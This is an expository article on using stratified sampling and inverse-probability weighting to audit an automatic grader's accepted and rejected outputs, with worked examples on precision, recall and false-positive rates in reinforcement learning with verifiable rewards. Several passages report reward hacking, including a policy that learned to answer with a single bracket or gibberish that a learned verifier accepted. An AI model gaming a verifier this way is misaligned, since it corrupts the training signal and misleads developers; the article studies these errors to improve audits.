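# Stratified and importance sampling for auditing an automatic grader's accepted and rejected outputs

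## Why does a uniform random audit misjudge a grader?

An automatic grader is a program or model that accepts or rejects each of another model's outputs. Developers use graders to score benchmarks, filter training data and produce the reward signal in reinforcement learning. Some graders compare a final answer with an answer key, some run a submitted program against unit tests, and some are language models that read the output and judge it. Any of them can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. To find out how often this happens, people audit the grader by taking a sample of its decisions, establishing independently whether each output is correct, and comparing the results with the grader's decisions.

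Judging outputs independently takes the most work, so an audit usually covers a few hundred outputs out of many thousands. The simplest design, a uniform random sample, gives every output the same chance of selection. Stratified sampling splits the outputs into groups, such as accepted and rejected, and samples each group at its own rate. Importance sampling gives individual outputs different chances of selection. Both need a correction afterwards to account for these differences. The extra work can be worthwhile because a uniform sample performs poorly when a grader accepts very few outputs or nearly all of them.

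The pool is the finite set of outputs the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. The verdict is the grader's decision to accept or reject an output, and the auditor has it for the whole pool because the grader has already run. The gold label is the trusted judgement of whether the output is correct, and the auditor has it only for outputs that somebody has checked. The policy is the model whose outputs the grader judges. A grader whose verdict serves as a training reward is usually called a verifier.

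### The table of verdict against truth

Every output in the pool belongs in one cell of a two-by-two table, according to its verdict and its true status. Take a pool of 100,000 outputs with these counts:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Rejected | 1,900 | 93,100 | 95,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Before the audit, the auditor can see only the row totals of 5,000 acceptances and 95,000 rejections, which give an acceptance rate of 5%. The audit has to estimate the other numbers. This skew is common when the problems are hard for the policy. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on 5,000 difficult mathematics questions with eight attempts at each, and early in training the verifier rejected all eight attempts at about half of the questions.

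Five rates describe the grader's mistakes, and they differ in what the auditor has to label in order to estimate them.

| Rate | Meaning | Value in this pool | Gold labels needed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 4,000 / 5,000 = 80% | Accepted outputs |
| False omission rate | Share of rejected outputs that are correct | 1,900 / 95,000 = 2% | Rejected outputs |
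| Recall | Share of correct outputs that the grader accepts | 4,000 / 5,900 = 67.8% | Both |
| False-negative rate | Share of correct outputs that the grader rejects | 1,900 / 5,900 = 32.2% | Both |
| False-positive rate | Share of incorrect outputs that the grader accepts | 1,000 / 94,100 = 1.1% | Both |

Each metric's entry in the last column follows from its denominator. Precision and the false omission rate each divide by a row total, which the auditor knows before labelling anything. Recall, the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate divide by a column total, the number of outputs that are really correct or really incorrect, which is unknown until both accepted and rejected outputs have gold labels. An auditor who checks only accepted outputs can learn that about 4,000 of them are correct, but not whether those 4,000 are nearly all the correct outputs in the pool or a small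 fraction.

The false omission rate and the false-negative rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 1,900 wrongly rejected outputs, but here they are 2% and 32%. Published work also mixes up such terms. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based verifier had marked as wrong and found that 38.5% were correct, which is a false omission rate, but their abstract presents the figure as a share of all model-generated responses. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a paper on machine-written checkers for mathematical counterexamples, reports a "false-accept rate" of 2.0% because 2 of 101 accepted outputs were invalid. This is one minus precision, not the share of invalid outputs that the checkers accept, which can't be estimated without the rejected outputs. Some machine-learning papers use terms from medical statistics, sensitivity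 for recall and specificity for one minus the false-positive rate. One example is *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which measures how often models judge each other's answers correctly.

### What the errors do when the verdict is the reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy produces several outputs for a prompt, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the update makes outputs with above-average reward more likely. The update therefore makes wrongly accepted outputs more likely and wrongly rejected ones less likely. If the verifier rejects every output for a prompt, the prompt contributes no learning signal.

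Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to learning in a simplified mathematical model of the process. They found that the direction of change depends on a single number, Youden's index:

J = recall − false-positive rate.

When J is positive, training makes wrong outputs less likely. When J is zero, training has no systematic direction, and when J is negative, wrong outputs come to dominate. Rad and colleagues reproduced the boundary at zero in experiments with a small model on Python programming, where they corrupted the rewards by controlled amounts. In the pool above, J is 0.678 − 0.011, or about 0.67. The formula uses neither precision nor the false omission rate. Estimating either of its terms requires labels for both accepted and rejected outputs, which is one reason an audit of accepted outputs alone cannot show whether a verifier is fit to train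 on.

Researchers disagree about whether false positives or false negatives do more harm in training. Rad and colleagues predict from theory that noise slows learning but does not lower the final accuracy, as long as J stays positive. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested that prediction with two small models on grade-school mathematics. The loss of accuracy persisted even with much more compute, and false negatives did damage faster than false positives. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude from Rad and colleagues' programming experiments that false positives do more harm. At the same J of 0.3, training ended at a score of 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The two findings need not contradict each other, because the tasks and models differ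 and the comparisons hold different things fixed. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that the frequency of an error matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. A false positive that depends on a feature the policy can reproduce, such as a particular opening phrase, can ruin a training run even if it is rare at the start. Given this disagreement, an auditor has no good reason to measure only one kind of error.

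Which kind of error is more likely depends on how the grader works. Checkers that match answers by rule tend to reject correct answers written in a form the rules don't cover. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a case where the answer key has π/4 and the model wrote 45°. The researchers measured three widely used rule-based verifiers on four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o to supply the gold labels. Precision was about 99% or higher, while recall ranged from 78% to 95%. On general science questions, recall was below 60% for all three. Recall also fell as the models producing the answers got stronger, which is a problem because the verifiers are meant to train stronger models.

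Language models used as judges tend to err towards accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A language-model verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, while a rule checker had no false positives and a false-negative rate of 10.4%. The bias towards accepting can grow when a policy is trained against the judge. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model as a verifier, and it did well on a fixed test set. But after about 450 training iterations, the rewards it gave rose far above what GPT-4o would have given. By then the policy had learned to answer with a single bracket or long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both.

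These tendencies have clear exceptions. Unit tests are a kind of rule, but they mostly err by accepting, because a wrong program can pass every test someone thought to write. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model, a network trained to score answers, that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on its family. An auditor can start with a guess about where the mistakes are, but still has to check both accepted and rejected outputs.

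### A uniform audit of 400 outputs

Suppose the auditor can afford 400 gold labels and draws them uniformly from the pool of 100,000. On average the sample has the same proportions as the pool:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Rejected | 7.6 | 372.4 | 380 |
| Total | 23.6 | 376.4 | 400 |

The estimate of precision comes from the top row alone. If m accepted outputs are in the sample and the true precision is P, the share of them that turn out to be correct has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/m), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With P = 0.80 and m = 20,

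margin for precision = 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 20) = 0.175,

or 17.5 percentage points.

Recall works in the same way with a different group. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that under uniform sampling the variance of the estimated recall R is approximately R(1 − R)/(nε), where n is the number of labels and ε is the share of the pool that is correct. The product nε is simply the number of correct outputs that the auditor should expect to find. Here ε is 5.9% and nε is 23.6, so

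margin for recall = 1.96 × √(0.678 × 0.322 / 23.6) = 0.189,

or about 19 points.

After 400 labels, the auditor can report only that precision is between 62% and 98% and recall is between 49% and 87%. At 49% recall, the verifier rejects about half of the policy's correct outputs, while at 87% it rejects about an eighth. The decision whether to repair the verifier would usually differ between those two cases.

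A uniform random audit does not favour any cell of the table, so its estimates are correct on average, apart from a small bias in ratios such as recall that disappears as the sample grows. But an auditor runs the audit only once, and the number of accepted outputs in the sample varies by chance. In about 95% of such audits it would fall between 12 and 28. The margin for precision is about 23 points with 12 accepted outputs and about 15 with 28. Even these margins are somewhat optimistic, because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) notes that this approximation needs at least 5 or 10 observations in every cell. Here the cell for wrong acceptances holds 4 on average.

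The same 400 labels put overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that agree with the truth, at 97.1% with a margin of 1.6 points. High accuracy is weak evidence of a good grader in this pool, because a grader that rejected everything would score 94.1%. The labels put the false omission rate at 2% with a margin of 1.4 points. That small margin creates a large uncertainty about recall, because the 95,000 rejected outputs far outnumber the correct outputs in the pool. If the true rate is 0.6%, the grader has wrongly rejected about 560 outputs, and if it is 3.4%, about 3,240. Even if the auditor knew the precision exactly, recall could be anywhere between 55% and 88%.

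About 372 of the 400 labels, or 93%, go to rejected outputs that really are wrong. The auditor could not bound the false omission rate without these labels, but the allocation is inefficient. The audit puts 380 labels into the rejected group, where 98% of verdicts are right, and only 20 into the accepted group, where 20% are wrong.

### The same audit late in training

Training changes the pool of outputs being audited, because it rewards outputs that the verifier accepts and so pushes the acceptance rate up whether or not correctness improves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies an idealised, continuous version of training with a fixed verifier. In that setting the average acceptance rate can never fall, but the share of accepted outputs that are wrong can rise or fall. If p is the acceptance rate and q is that share, the proportion of outputs that are both accepted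 and correct is p(1 − q), which falls whenever p times the rate of change of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of change of p. The paper assumes for simplicity that the verifier accepts every correct output, so at such moments the policy gets worse while the reward rises. It also proves that the training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors, so someone has to supply gold labels.

A late pool of 100,000 outputs might look like this:

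| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 93,100 | 1,900 | 95,000 |
| Rejected | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 95,600 | 4,400 | 100,000 |

The verifier now accepts 1,900 of the policy's 4,400 wrong outputs, a false-positive rate of 43%, compared with 1% in the earlier pool. Precision is 98% and recall is 97.4%, so anyone who looked only at those two numbers would conclude that the verifier had become excellent.

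The false-positive rate can rise like this even if the verifier's rules don't change. Between the two pools, wrong acceptances rose only from 1,000 to 1,900, while the number of wrong outputs the verifier caught fell from 93,100 to 2,500. A policy that learns from a verifier stops producing the mistakes the verifier penalises, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately the ones it accepts. Some evidence for this kind of shift comes from comparisons between generating models, though not from a training run. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier working without an answer key whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model generating the answers got stronger. The false-positive rate therefore depends on both the verifier and the pool, and a figure from the start of training can be badly out of date by the end.

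Now repeat the uniform audit of 400. It should contain 380 accepted outputs, of which 7.6 are wrong, and 20 rejected outputs, of which 10 are wrong. The margin for precision is 1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / 380), or 1.4 points, which is as good as anyone could want. The false-positive rate describes the incorrect outputs, and the auditor should expect only 17.6 of those:

margin for the false-positive rate = 1.96 × √(0.432 × 0.568 / 17.6) = 0.231,

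or about 23 points. The verifier might be accepting a fifth of all wrong outputs, or two thirds. Youden's index inherits the uncertainty. Its true value in this pool is 0.54, and with recall taken as known the audit would leave it anywhere between about 0.31 and 0.77, although in the theory of Rad and colleagues it governs how fast the policy learns.

The margins for the two pools show the same pattern in reverse:

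| Pool | Rate | True value | Relevant outputs among 400 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% accepted | Precision | 80% | 20 accepted | ±17.5 points |
| 5% accepted | Recall | 67.8% | 23.6 correct | ±19 points |
| 5% accepted | False-positive rate | 1.1% | 376.4 incorrect | ±1.0 point |
| 95% accepted | Precision | 98% | 380 accepted | ±1.4 points |
| 95% accepted | Recall | 97.4% | 382.4 correct | ±1.6 points |
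| 95% accepted | False-positive rate | 43% | 17.6 incorrect | ±23 points |

### The number of informative outputs

All six margins come from the formula 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/m), where r is the rate and m is the number of audited outputs in the group that the rate describes. These informative outputs are the accepted ones for precision, the correct ones for recall, and the incorrect ones for the false-positive rate. The size of the audit affects the margin only through m. The size of the pool hardly matters, provided the audit covers a small part of it, so a uniform audit of 400 would give practically the same margins for a pool of ten million with the same proportions.

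A uniform audit therefore needs many labels to estimate precision well. In the first pool, a 5-point margin on precision requires 246 accepted outputs, and because only one output in twenty is accepted, the auditor would have to label about 4,900 to find them. Doubling the original audit to 800 labels would reduce the margin on precision only from 17.5 points to 12.4. A 5-point margin on recall requires about 336 correct outputs, or about 5,700 labels. In the late-training pool, a 5-point margin on the false-positive rate requires 377 incorrect outputs, or nearly 8,600 labels.

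Email classification had this problem long before language models were trained on graders' verdicts. Shang and colleagues monitored classifiers that sort incoming mail at Yahoo and needed to estimate both precision and recall to within 5 points. In their example, a uniform sample of 5,000 hand-labelled emails included 4,732 that the classifier had correctly left out of the category. The precision estimate depended on the 160 emails the classifier had flagged, and the recall estimate on the 246 that belonged to the category. Their margins of error were 5.3 and 6.2 points, so both missed the target despite the 5,000 labels.

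Medical researchers plan for the same effect when they evaluate diagnostic tests. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* has a table of sample sizes for tests that detect an inherited enzyme deficiency. For a test with an expected sensitivity of 80% and a confidence interval 10 points wide, a study needs 264 people who have the deficiency, however common it is. That means testing 1,320 people if a fifth of the population has the deficiency, and 2,640 if a tenth does. Narrower intervals require many more people. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives 3,415 subjects for the same sensitivity with a margin of 3 points, at a prevalence of 20%.

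An audit large enough for one purpose can be far too small for another. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built language-model scanners that read transcripts of benchmark runs and flag defects, such as an answer left in the test environment. They calculated that people would have to read about 75 transcripts, and find no defects, to rule out a defect rate above 5%. People would need to read about 200 to estimate the defect rate with reasonable precision. Estimating the scanners' recall would require about 100 confirmed defects, which means reading around 1,000 transcripts if the defect rate is 10%.

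Mohl and colleagues therefore drew flagged and unflagged transcripts separately instead of taking a simple random sample, then weighted the results to restore the original proportions. They still fell short of 100 confirmed defects, and their recall estimates had wide intervals. This reflects a limit on how much verdicts can help an auditor. An auditor who wants 246 accepted outputs can draw them without labeling any outputs to find them, because the verdict shows which outputs were accepted. But the verdict doesn't show which rejected outputs are correct. In the first pool, one rejected output in fifty is correct, so an auditor who has only the verdict must label about fifty rejected outputs to find each correct one.

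## How are precision and recall recovered from an unequal sample?

Because the verdicts are on record, an auditor can choose how many accepted and how many rejected outputs to label. Suppose that in the first pool the 400 labels go to 200 outputs drawn at random from the 5,000 acceptances and 200 drawn at random from the 95,000 rejections. On average the results look like this:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
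|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Rejected | 4 | 196 | 200 |

Calculating recall directly from the first column overstates it. The sample has 164 correct outputs and the grader accepted 160 of them, or 97.6%, but true recall in this pool is 67.8%. An auditor using the sample figure would conclude that the grader rejects about one correct output in forty, when it rejects about one in three.

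The mistake comes from ignoring the sampling rates. The audit sampled one in 25 accepted outputs but only one in 475 rejected outputs, so a correct output was 19 times as likely to enter the sample if the grader had accepted it. This raises the ratio of correct acceptances to wrong rejections from about 2.1 in the pool to 40 in the sample. The false-positive rate is also wrong, at 40/236, or 17%, instead of 1.1%.

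In the late-training pool, where the grader accepts 95% of outputs, the same equal split distorts both rates in the opposite direction. On average, 4 of the 200 accepted outputs and 100 of the 200 rejected outputs would be incorrect. Recall calculated from the raw counts would be 66% instead of 97.4%, and the false-positive rate (the share of incorrect outputs that the grader accepts) would be 4% instead of 43%.

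Precision needs no correction. It is calculated only from accepted outputs, which all had the same 1-in-25 chance of selection, so sampling shrinks the numerator and the denominator equally. The estimate is 160/200, or 80%. The false omission rate is calculated only from rejected outputs, so its estimate of 4/200 needs no correction either. Recall and the false-positive rate combine the two groups, which were sampled at different rates, so they need a correction.

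Medical researchers call this mistake verification bias. Doctors usually order the definitive test for patients whose screening test was positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes a screening test look more sensitive and less specific than it is. Cronin and Vickers give a hypothetical example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). Imaging is abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal imaging, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Correction lowers the estimate of sensitivity to 57% and raises that of specificity to 91%.

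### Weighting each label

Weighting each audited output by the inverse of its selection probability corrects for the unequal sampling. An output with a 1-in-475 chance of selection counts as 475 outputs. Let yᵢ be the quantity to add up over the pool, for example 1 if output i is accepted and correct and 0 otherwise, and let πᵢ be the output's inclusion probability, which is its chance of being audited under the design. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the pool total T is the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the audited outputs.

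To see that it is right on average, let Iᵢ be 1 if the audit selects output i and 0 if it does not. The average value of Iᵢ is πᵢ, so

T̂ = Σ Iᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the whole pool,

E[T̂] = Σ πᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ = Σ yᵢ = T.

Only the selection is random in this argument. It needs no assumption about how the grader works or which outputs it finds difficult.

In the example the weights are 5,000/200 = 25 for accepted outputs and 95,000/200 = 475 for rejected ones:

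| Group | Audited | Weight | Estimated number in pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correct | 160 | 25 | 4,000 |
| Accepted, incorrect | 40 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Rejected, correct | 4 | 475 | 1,900 |
| Rejected, incorrect | 196 | 475 | 93,100 |

Recall is 4,000/5,900, or 67.8%, and the false-positive rate is 1,000/94,100, or 1.1%. Shang and colleagues write the same correction for recall with a single number s, the sampling rate for the accepted group divided by the sampling rate for the rejected group. Each correct output in the rejected sample counts s times. Here s is 19, so recall is 160/(160 + 19 × 4).

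Wadekar and Reiter (2023), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, tested these weighted estimates against known population values. They treated 116,761 respondents to a drug-use survey as the whole population and drew 500 samples that over-represented the oldest and youngest age groups. A logistic regression that predicted drug use had an average sensitivity (recall) of 47.7% in the population. The unweighted estimates averaged 42.6% and the weighted ones 47.8%. For a random forest, weighting closed most of the gap, with a population value of 46.0%, an unweighted average of 39.9% and a weighted average of 44.4%.

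The table recovers the pool exactly only because it uses the average counts. A real audit might find three correct outputs among the 200 rejections, which gives an estimated recall of 73.7%, or five, which gives 62.7%.

Each estimated total is unbiased, but estimated recall is slightly biased because it is a ratio of two such totals. Finding two correct outputs among the audited rejections instead of four raises estimated recall by 13 points, while finding six lowers it by only 9. Averaged over all the samples this audit could draw, estimated recall is about 69.5%, or 1.7 points too high. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives a worse case from document search. With 100 labels in each group and only three relevant documents expected among the unretrieved ones, the estimates average 31% when true recall is 25%. Estimated precision doesn't have this bias here because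 the number of audited acceptances is fixed in advance.

### Dividing by the pool size or by the sum of the weights

The auditor can turn an estimated total into a share by dividing it by either the known number of outputs or the sum of the weights, which estimates that number. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the Hájek estimator. In the audit above, both divisors give the same share because 200 weights of 25 and 200 weights of 475 add up to 100,000, the number of outputs.

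The two estimators differ when chance determines how many outputs the auditor labels, as when a program randomly selects or skips each output as it arrives. With a 4% chance of selecting each of the 5,000 accepted outputs, the audit would select 200 on average, but 220 would not be unusual. If 176 of the 220 are correct, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 176 × 25 = 4,400 correct acceptances. Dividing by the known total of 5,000 gives a precision of 88%, while dividing by the sum of the weights, 5,500, gives 80%. If all 220 were correct, dividing by 5,000 would give a precision of 110%.

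Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, derive a formula that shows which estimator is steadier when each selection is independent. In a large pool, the variance of the estimated mean is proportional to the average of

((1 − π)/π) × (y − λμ)²,

where μ is the true mean, λ is 0 for Horvitz–Thompson and λ is 1 for Hájek. If every output has the same chance of selection, the Hájek variance is 1 − μ times the other. For a precision of 80% that is one fifth. For a false omission rate of 2% it is 98%, so the choice hardly matters.

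The Hájek estimator is usually better than Horvitz–Thompson, but it can be worse when the design favours the outputs that contribute most to the total. Statisticians generally prefer Hájek when the values are close to their mean, when the sample size is random, or when the chance of selection is weakly or negatively related to the value, according to the R Project's *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2023). An audit that favours accepted outputs does not meet the last condition, because accepted outputs are much more often correct. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the share of the whole pool that is correct, and independently selects accepted outputs at a rate of 1 in 25 and rejected outputs at 1 in 475. By Khan and Ugander's formula, the Horvitz–Thompson variance is then about 4% lower than the Hájek variance.

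A third option is to divide by the sum of the weights separately within the accepted and rejected groups, then multiply each group's share by its known size. In the same example, its variance is about 10% below that of Horvitz–Thompson and 13% below that of Hájek. It also changes the recall estimate, whereas a single divisor for the whole pool has no effect on recall because it cancels from the ratio.

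### The variance of recall

Let A be the number of correct accepted outputs in the pool and B the number of correct rejected ones, so that recall is R = A/(A + B). Let P be precision and F the false omission rate, and suppose the audit labels n₁ of the N₁ accepted outputs and n₀ of the N₀ rejected ones. The two estimated totals have variances

Var(Â) = N₁² P(1 − P)/n₁ and Var(B̂) = N₀² F(1 − F)/n₀.

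If the audit covers a sizeable part of a group, the auditor should multiply that group's variance by the share left unaudited. In this example the shares are 96% and 99.8%, so the adjustment is negligible.

The delta method turns these into a variance for recall by treating R as a straight line near the true values of A and B. A small change in A changes R by B/(A + B)² times as much, and a small change in B changes it by −A/(A + B)² times as much. The auditor draws the two groups separately, so their errors are independent and the variances simply add:

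Var(R̂) ≈ [B² Var(Â) + A² Var(B̂)] / (A + B)⁴.

This is Webber's formula. Substituting A = N₁P and B = N₀F reduces it to a form that is easier to use:

standard error of R̂ ≈ R(1 − R) × √[ (1 − P)/(n₁P) + (1 − F)/(n₀F) ].

For the audit with 200 labels in each group,

margin for recall = 1.96 × 0.678 × 0.322 × √(0.00125 + 0.245) = 0.212,

or about 21 points. Compared with the uniform audit, the equal split has cut the margin for precision from 17.5 points to 5.5, but the margin for recall is slightly worse than the earlier 19.

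Under the square root, the accepted group contributes 0.00125 and the rejected group 0.245, so more than 99% of the variance comes from the rejections. When F is small, the rejected group's term is close to one divided by the number of correct rejected outputs the auditor expects to find. That number is four here, so B is uncertain by about half its value however many accepted outputs the auditor labels.

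The same formula works for the false-positive rate if 1 − P replaces P, 1 − F replaces F, and the false-positive rate replaces R. In the late-training pool, an equal split gives the false-positive rate a margin of 24 points, because the expected number of wrong acceptances in the audit is only four.

An auditor who corrects the estimate can still get its margin of error wrong. Applied to the 164 correct outputs in the sample, the formula for a uniform audit would give a margin of 7 points instead of 21, because it treats all 164 as equally informative even though 160 of them come from one group. In Webber's simulations, modelled on document searches for lawsuits, where relevant documents are rare, the 95% intervals from this shortcut contained the true recall only 70% of the time.

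### Better intervals for recall

A symmetric margin of error works poorly for recall, because the estimate's distribution is skewed when the audit finds few correct outputs among those the grader rejected. In Webber's reanalysis of a 2009 document-search competition, the symmetric method put the upper limit on one team's recall at 107%.

Shang and colleagues prefer an interval built on a logarithm. Recall depends on the labels only through the ratio of the false omission rate to precision:

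R = 1 / (1 + (N₀/N₁) × (F/P)).

The logarithm of F/P has a more symmetric distribution than recall does. Its standard error is the square-root term from the delta formula, without the factor R(1 − R). The auditor therefore computes

ln(F̂/P̂) ± 1.96 × √[ (1 − P̂)/(n₁P̂) + (1 − F̂)/(n₀F̂) ]

and converts both ends back into recall. In the example F̂/P̂ is 0.02/0.80 = 0.025, and its logarithm is −3.69 with a margin of 0.97. Recall is then between 44% and 85%, so the interval extends 23 points below the estimate and 17 above it.

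In an audit of this size, the logarithmic interval contains the true recall about 94% of the time and the symmetric interval about 88%, calculated over every count the audit could produce. Shang and colleagues simulated 12 combinations of sample size, acceptance rate, recall and sampling ratio, and their logarithmic intervals contained the true recall between 93.6% and 96.1% of the time. Those samples had 5,000 or 10,000 labels, and even the combinations with the fewest wrongly rejected items averaged nine or ten per sample.

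The bootstrap gives an interval for recall without the algebra. The auditor draws 200 outputs with replacement from the 200 audited acceptances, does the same for the 200 audited rejections, and computes weighted recall. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The auditor has to resample within each group because the design fixed the number of labels in each.

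| Method | 95% interval for recall, with 160 and 4 correct outputs found |
|---|---|
| Uniform-sample formula, wrongly applied | 61% to 75% |
| Delta method | 47% to 89% |
| Logarithm of F/P | 44% to 85% |
| Bootstrap within groups | about 50% to 90% |
| Webber's Bayesian interval | about 47% to 86% |

If the auditor drew outputs in groups, the bootstrap should also resample whole groups. For example, if the auditor draws prompts and labels all eight attempts at each one, the bootstrap should redraw whole prompts, because attempts at the same prompt resemble one another. *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (Iparragirre, Lumley and Barrio, 2026) simulates surveys that draw people in clusters and finds that a bootstrap that ignores the design tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

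For a group of n sampled outputs, the ordinary bootstrap understates the variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n, as *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014) notes. The error is negligible for 200 outputs but halves the estimated variance for two, so very small groups need an adjustment. The usual one is to redraw n − 1 outputs from each group and multiply their weights by n/(n − 1).

None of these adjustments helps if the audit finds no correct rejected outputs, which would happen in about 1.8% of audits like this one. Estimated recall is then 100%, the logarithm is undefined, and every bootstrap sample also gives 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published example in a 2004 study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the patients with a negative swab who were given the definitive test had the disease. One patient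 in that group with the disease would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the definitive test. They measured how well the screening test ranked people with the disease above people without it. The corrected estimates were close to the true value on average, but the bootstrap intervals contained that value only 77% of the time.

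Webber's Bayesian method handles a count of zero. It starts as if the auditor had already seen half a correct and half an incorrect output in each group, then adds the real labels. From the resulting distributions it draws thousands of plausible totals for A and B, computes recall for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of those values as the interval. In all three of Webber's simulated settings, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time on average. The symmetric intervals contained it only 86% of the time in the setting modelled on lawsuits.

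If the example audit found no correct rejections, the Bayesian interval for recall would run from about 77% to 100%. This still excludes the true recall of 67.8%, but it shows that perfect recall is uncertain. The Bayesian interval is the safest method in the table for an audit that expects only a few correct rejections.

### Using the acceptance count in a uniform audit

An auditor who has already drawn a uniform sample can use the known group sizes too. In the uniform audit of 400, the number of accepted outputs could easily be as low as 12 or as high as 28. Even if precision and the false omission rate in the sample matched the pool exactly, recall computed from the raw counts would be 55% with 12 accepted outputs and 75% with 28. This difference comes entirely from chance variation in how many accepted outputs were drawn, and the auditor can remove it by using the true acceptance rate,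 which is on record.

The method, called post-stratification, is to sort the labels by verdict after sampling and weight each group to its known size. If 12 accepted outputs turned up, each counts as 5,000/12, or about 417 outputs, and each of the 388 rejected ones counts as 95,000/388, or about 245. Estimated recall is then 67.8% in both cases. With the average counts of 20 and 380, the delta formula gives

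margin for recall = 1.96 × 0.678 × 0.322 × √(0.0125 + 0.129) = 0.161,

or 16 points instead of 19. Without post-stratification, the auditor would need about 550 labels to reach that margin. The margin for precision stays at 17.5 points, because the same 20 accepted outputs still supply all the information about it.

The gain can determine whether an audit meets its target. In the email example of Shang and colleagues, the target is a margin of 5 points, and the uniform sample gives a margin of 6.2 points for recall. Applying their formula for separately sampled groups to the same sample, with the share of flagged emails treated as known, reduces that margin to 4.8 points, though the margin for precision would still exceed 5.

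### What the auditor must know about the selection

Every result above requires each output in the pool to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the auditor leaves out outputs that are very long or that crashed the grader, weighting cannot correct for the omission, and the estimates describe only the rest of the pool. The chance can be as high as 1, so an auditor may label every output that a user complained about, as long as each of those outputs has a weight of 1 and the rest of the pool also has a chance of selection.

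Without random selection, we can conclude very little from the labels alone. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* illustrates this with the range of pool accuracies compatible with the revealed labels if each unaudited output could be either correct or incorrect. In the example, between 160 and 4,960 accepted outputs could be correct, and between 4 and 94,804 rejected ones. Recall could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.9%. Random sampling makes the extreme cases very improbable.

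Researchers who correct medical studies afterwards usually have to assume that whether a patient had the definitive test depends only on information in the data. Arifin and Yusof (2022) do so in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, for example. An auditor who selects outputs at random with chosen probabilities makes the equivalent assumption true by design.

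Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend random human audits for this reason whenever there is a budget for them. They set each case's chance of human review before the audit and keep it at or above a positive minimum. In a partly simulated comparison of four AI agents, correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates for the automatic judge left a largest bias of 24.5 percentage points. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

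The weights must also match the probabilities the auditor used to draw the sample. The R Project's document accidentally shows the effect of a mismatch. Its code draws one sample of Belgian municipalities with probabilities based on their size, but two of its four comparisons weight that sample using probabilities based on position in the list. For one of these two, the document reports an average Horvitz–Thompson estimate of 17.2 million, when the true total is 60,436.

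Nobody can reliably reconstruct selection probabilities from the labels later, so the auditor should record the following when drawing the sample:

- An identifier and a verdict for every output in the pool, the version of the grader, and the number of outputs in each group.
- The group and inclusion probability of every selected output.
- The selection code and random seed, and whether the audit drew a fixed number from each group or selected outputs independently. If probabilities vary within a group, the variance can also depend on how likely each pair of outputs was to enter the sample together, which the code determines.
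- The prompt behind each output, so that a bootstrap can redraw whole prompts if necessary.
- Every selected output that did not get a gold label, and the reason. If labellers skip a hard case and take the next one, hard cases no longer have the recorded chance of selection.
- The planned number of labels and the rule for stopping. Ordinary intervals assume that the auditor computes them once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When Ameur and colleagues recomputed such intervals after each of 3,000 cases, the true value stayed inside all of them in only 53.5% of their simulated audits.

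## How should the audit budget be split between accepted and rejected outputs?

Weighting corrects the estimates for any split of the labels, as long as both groups get some. The auditor can therefore choose the split that gives the narrowest margin of error for the rate that matters most.

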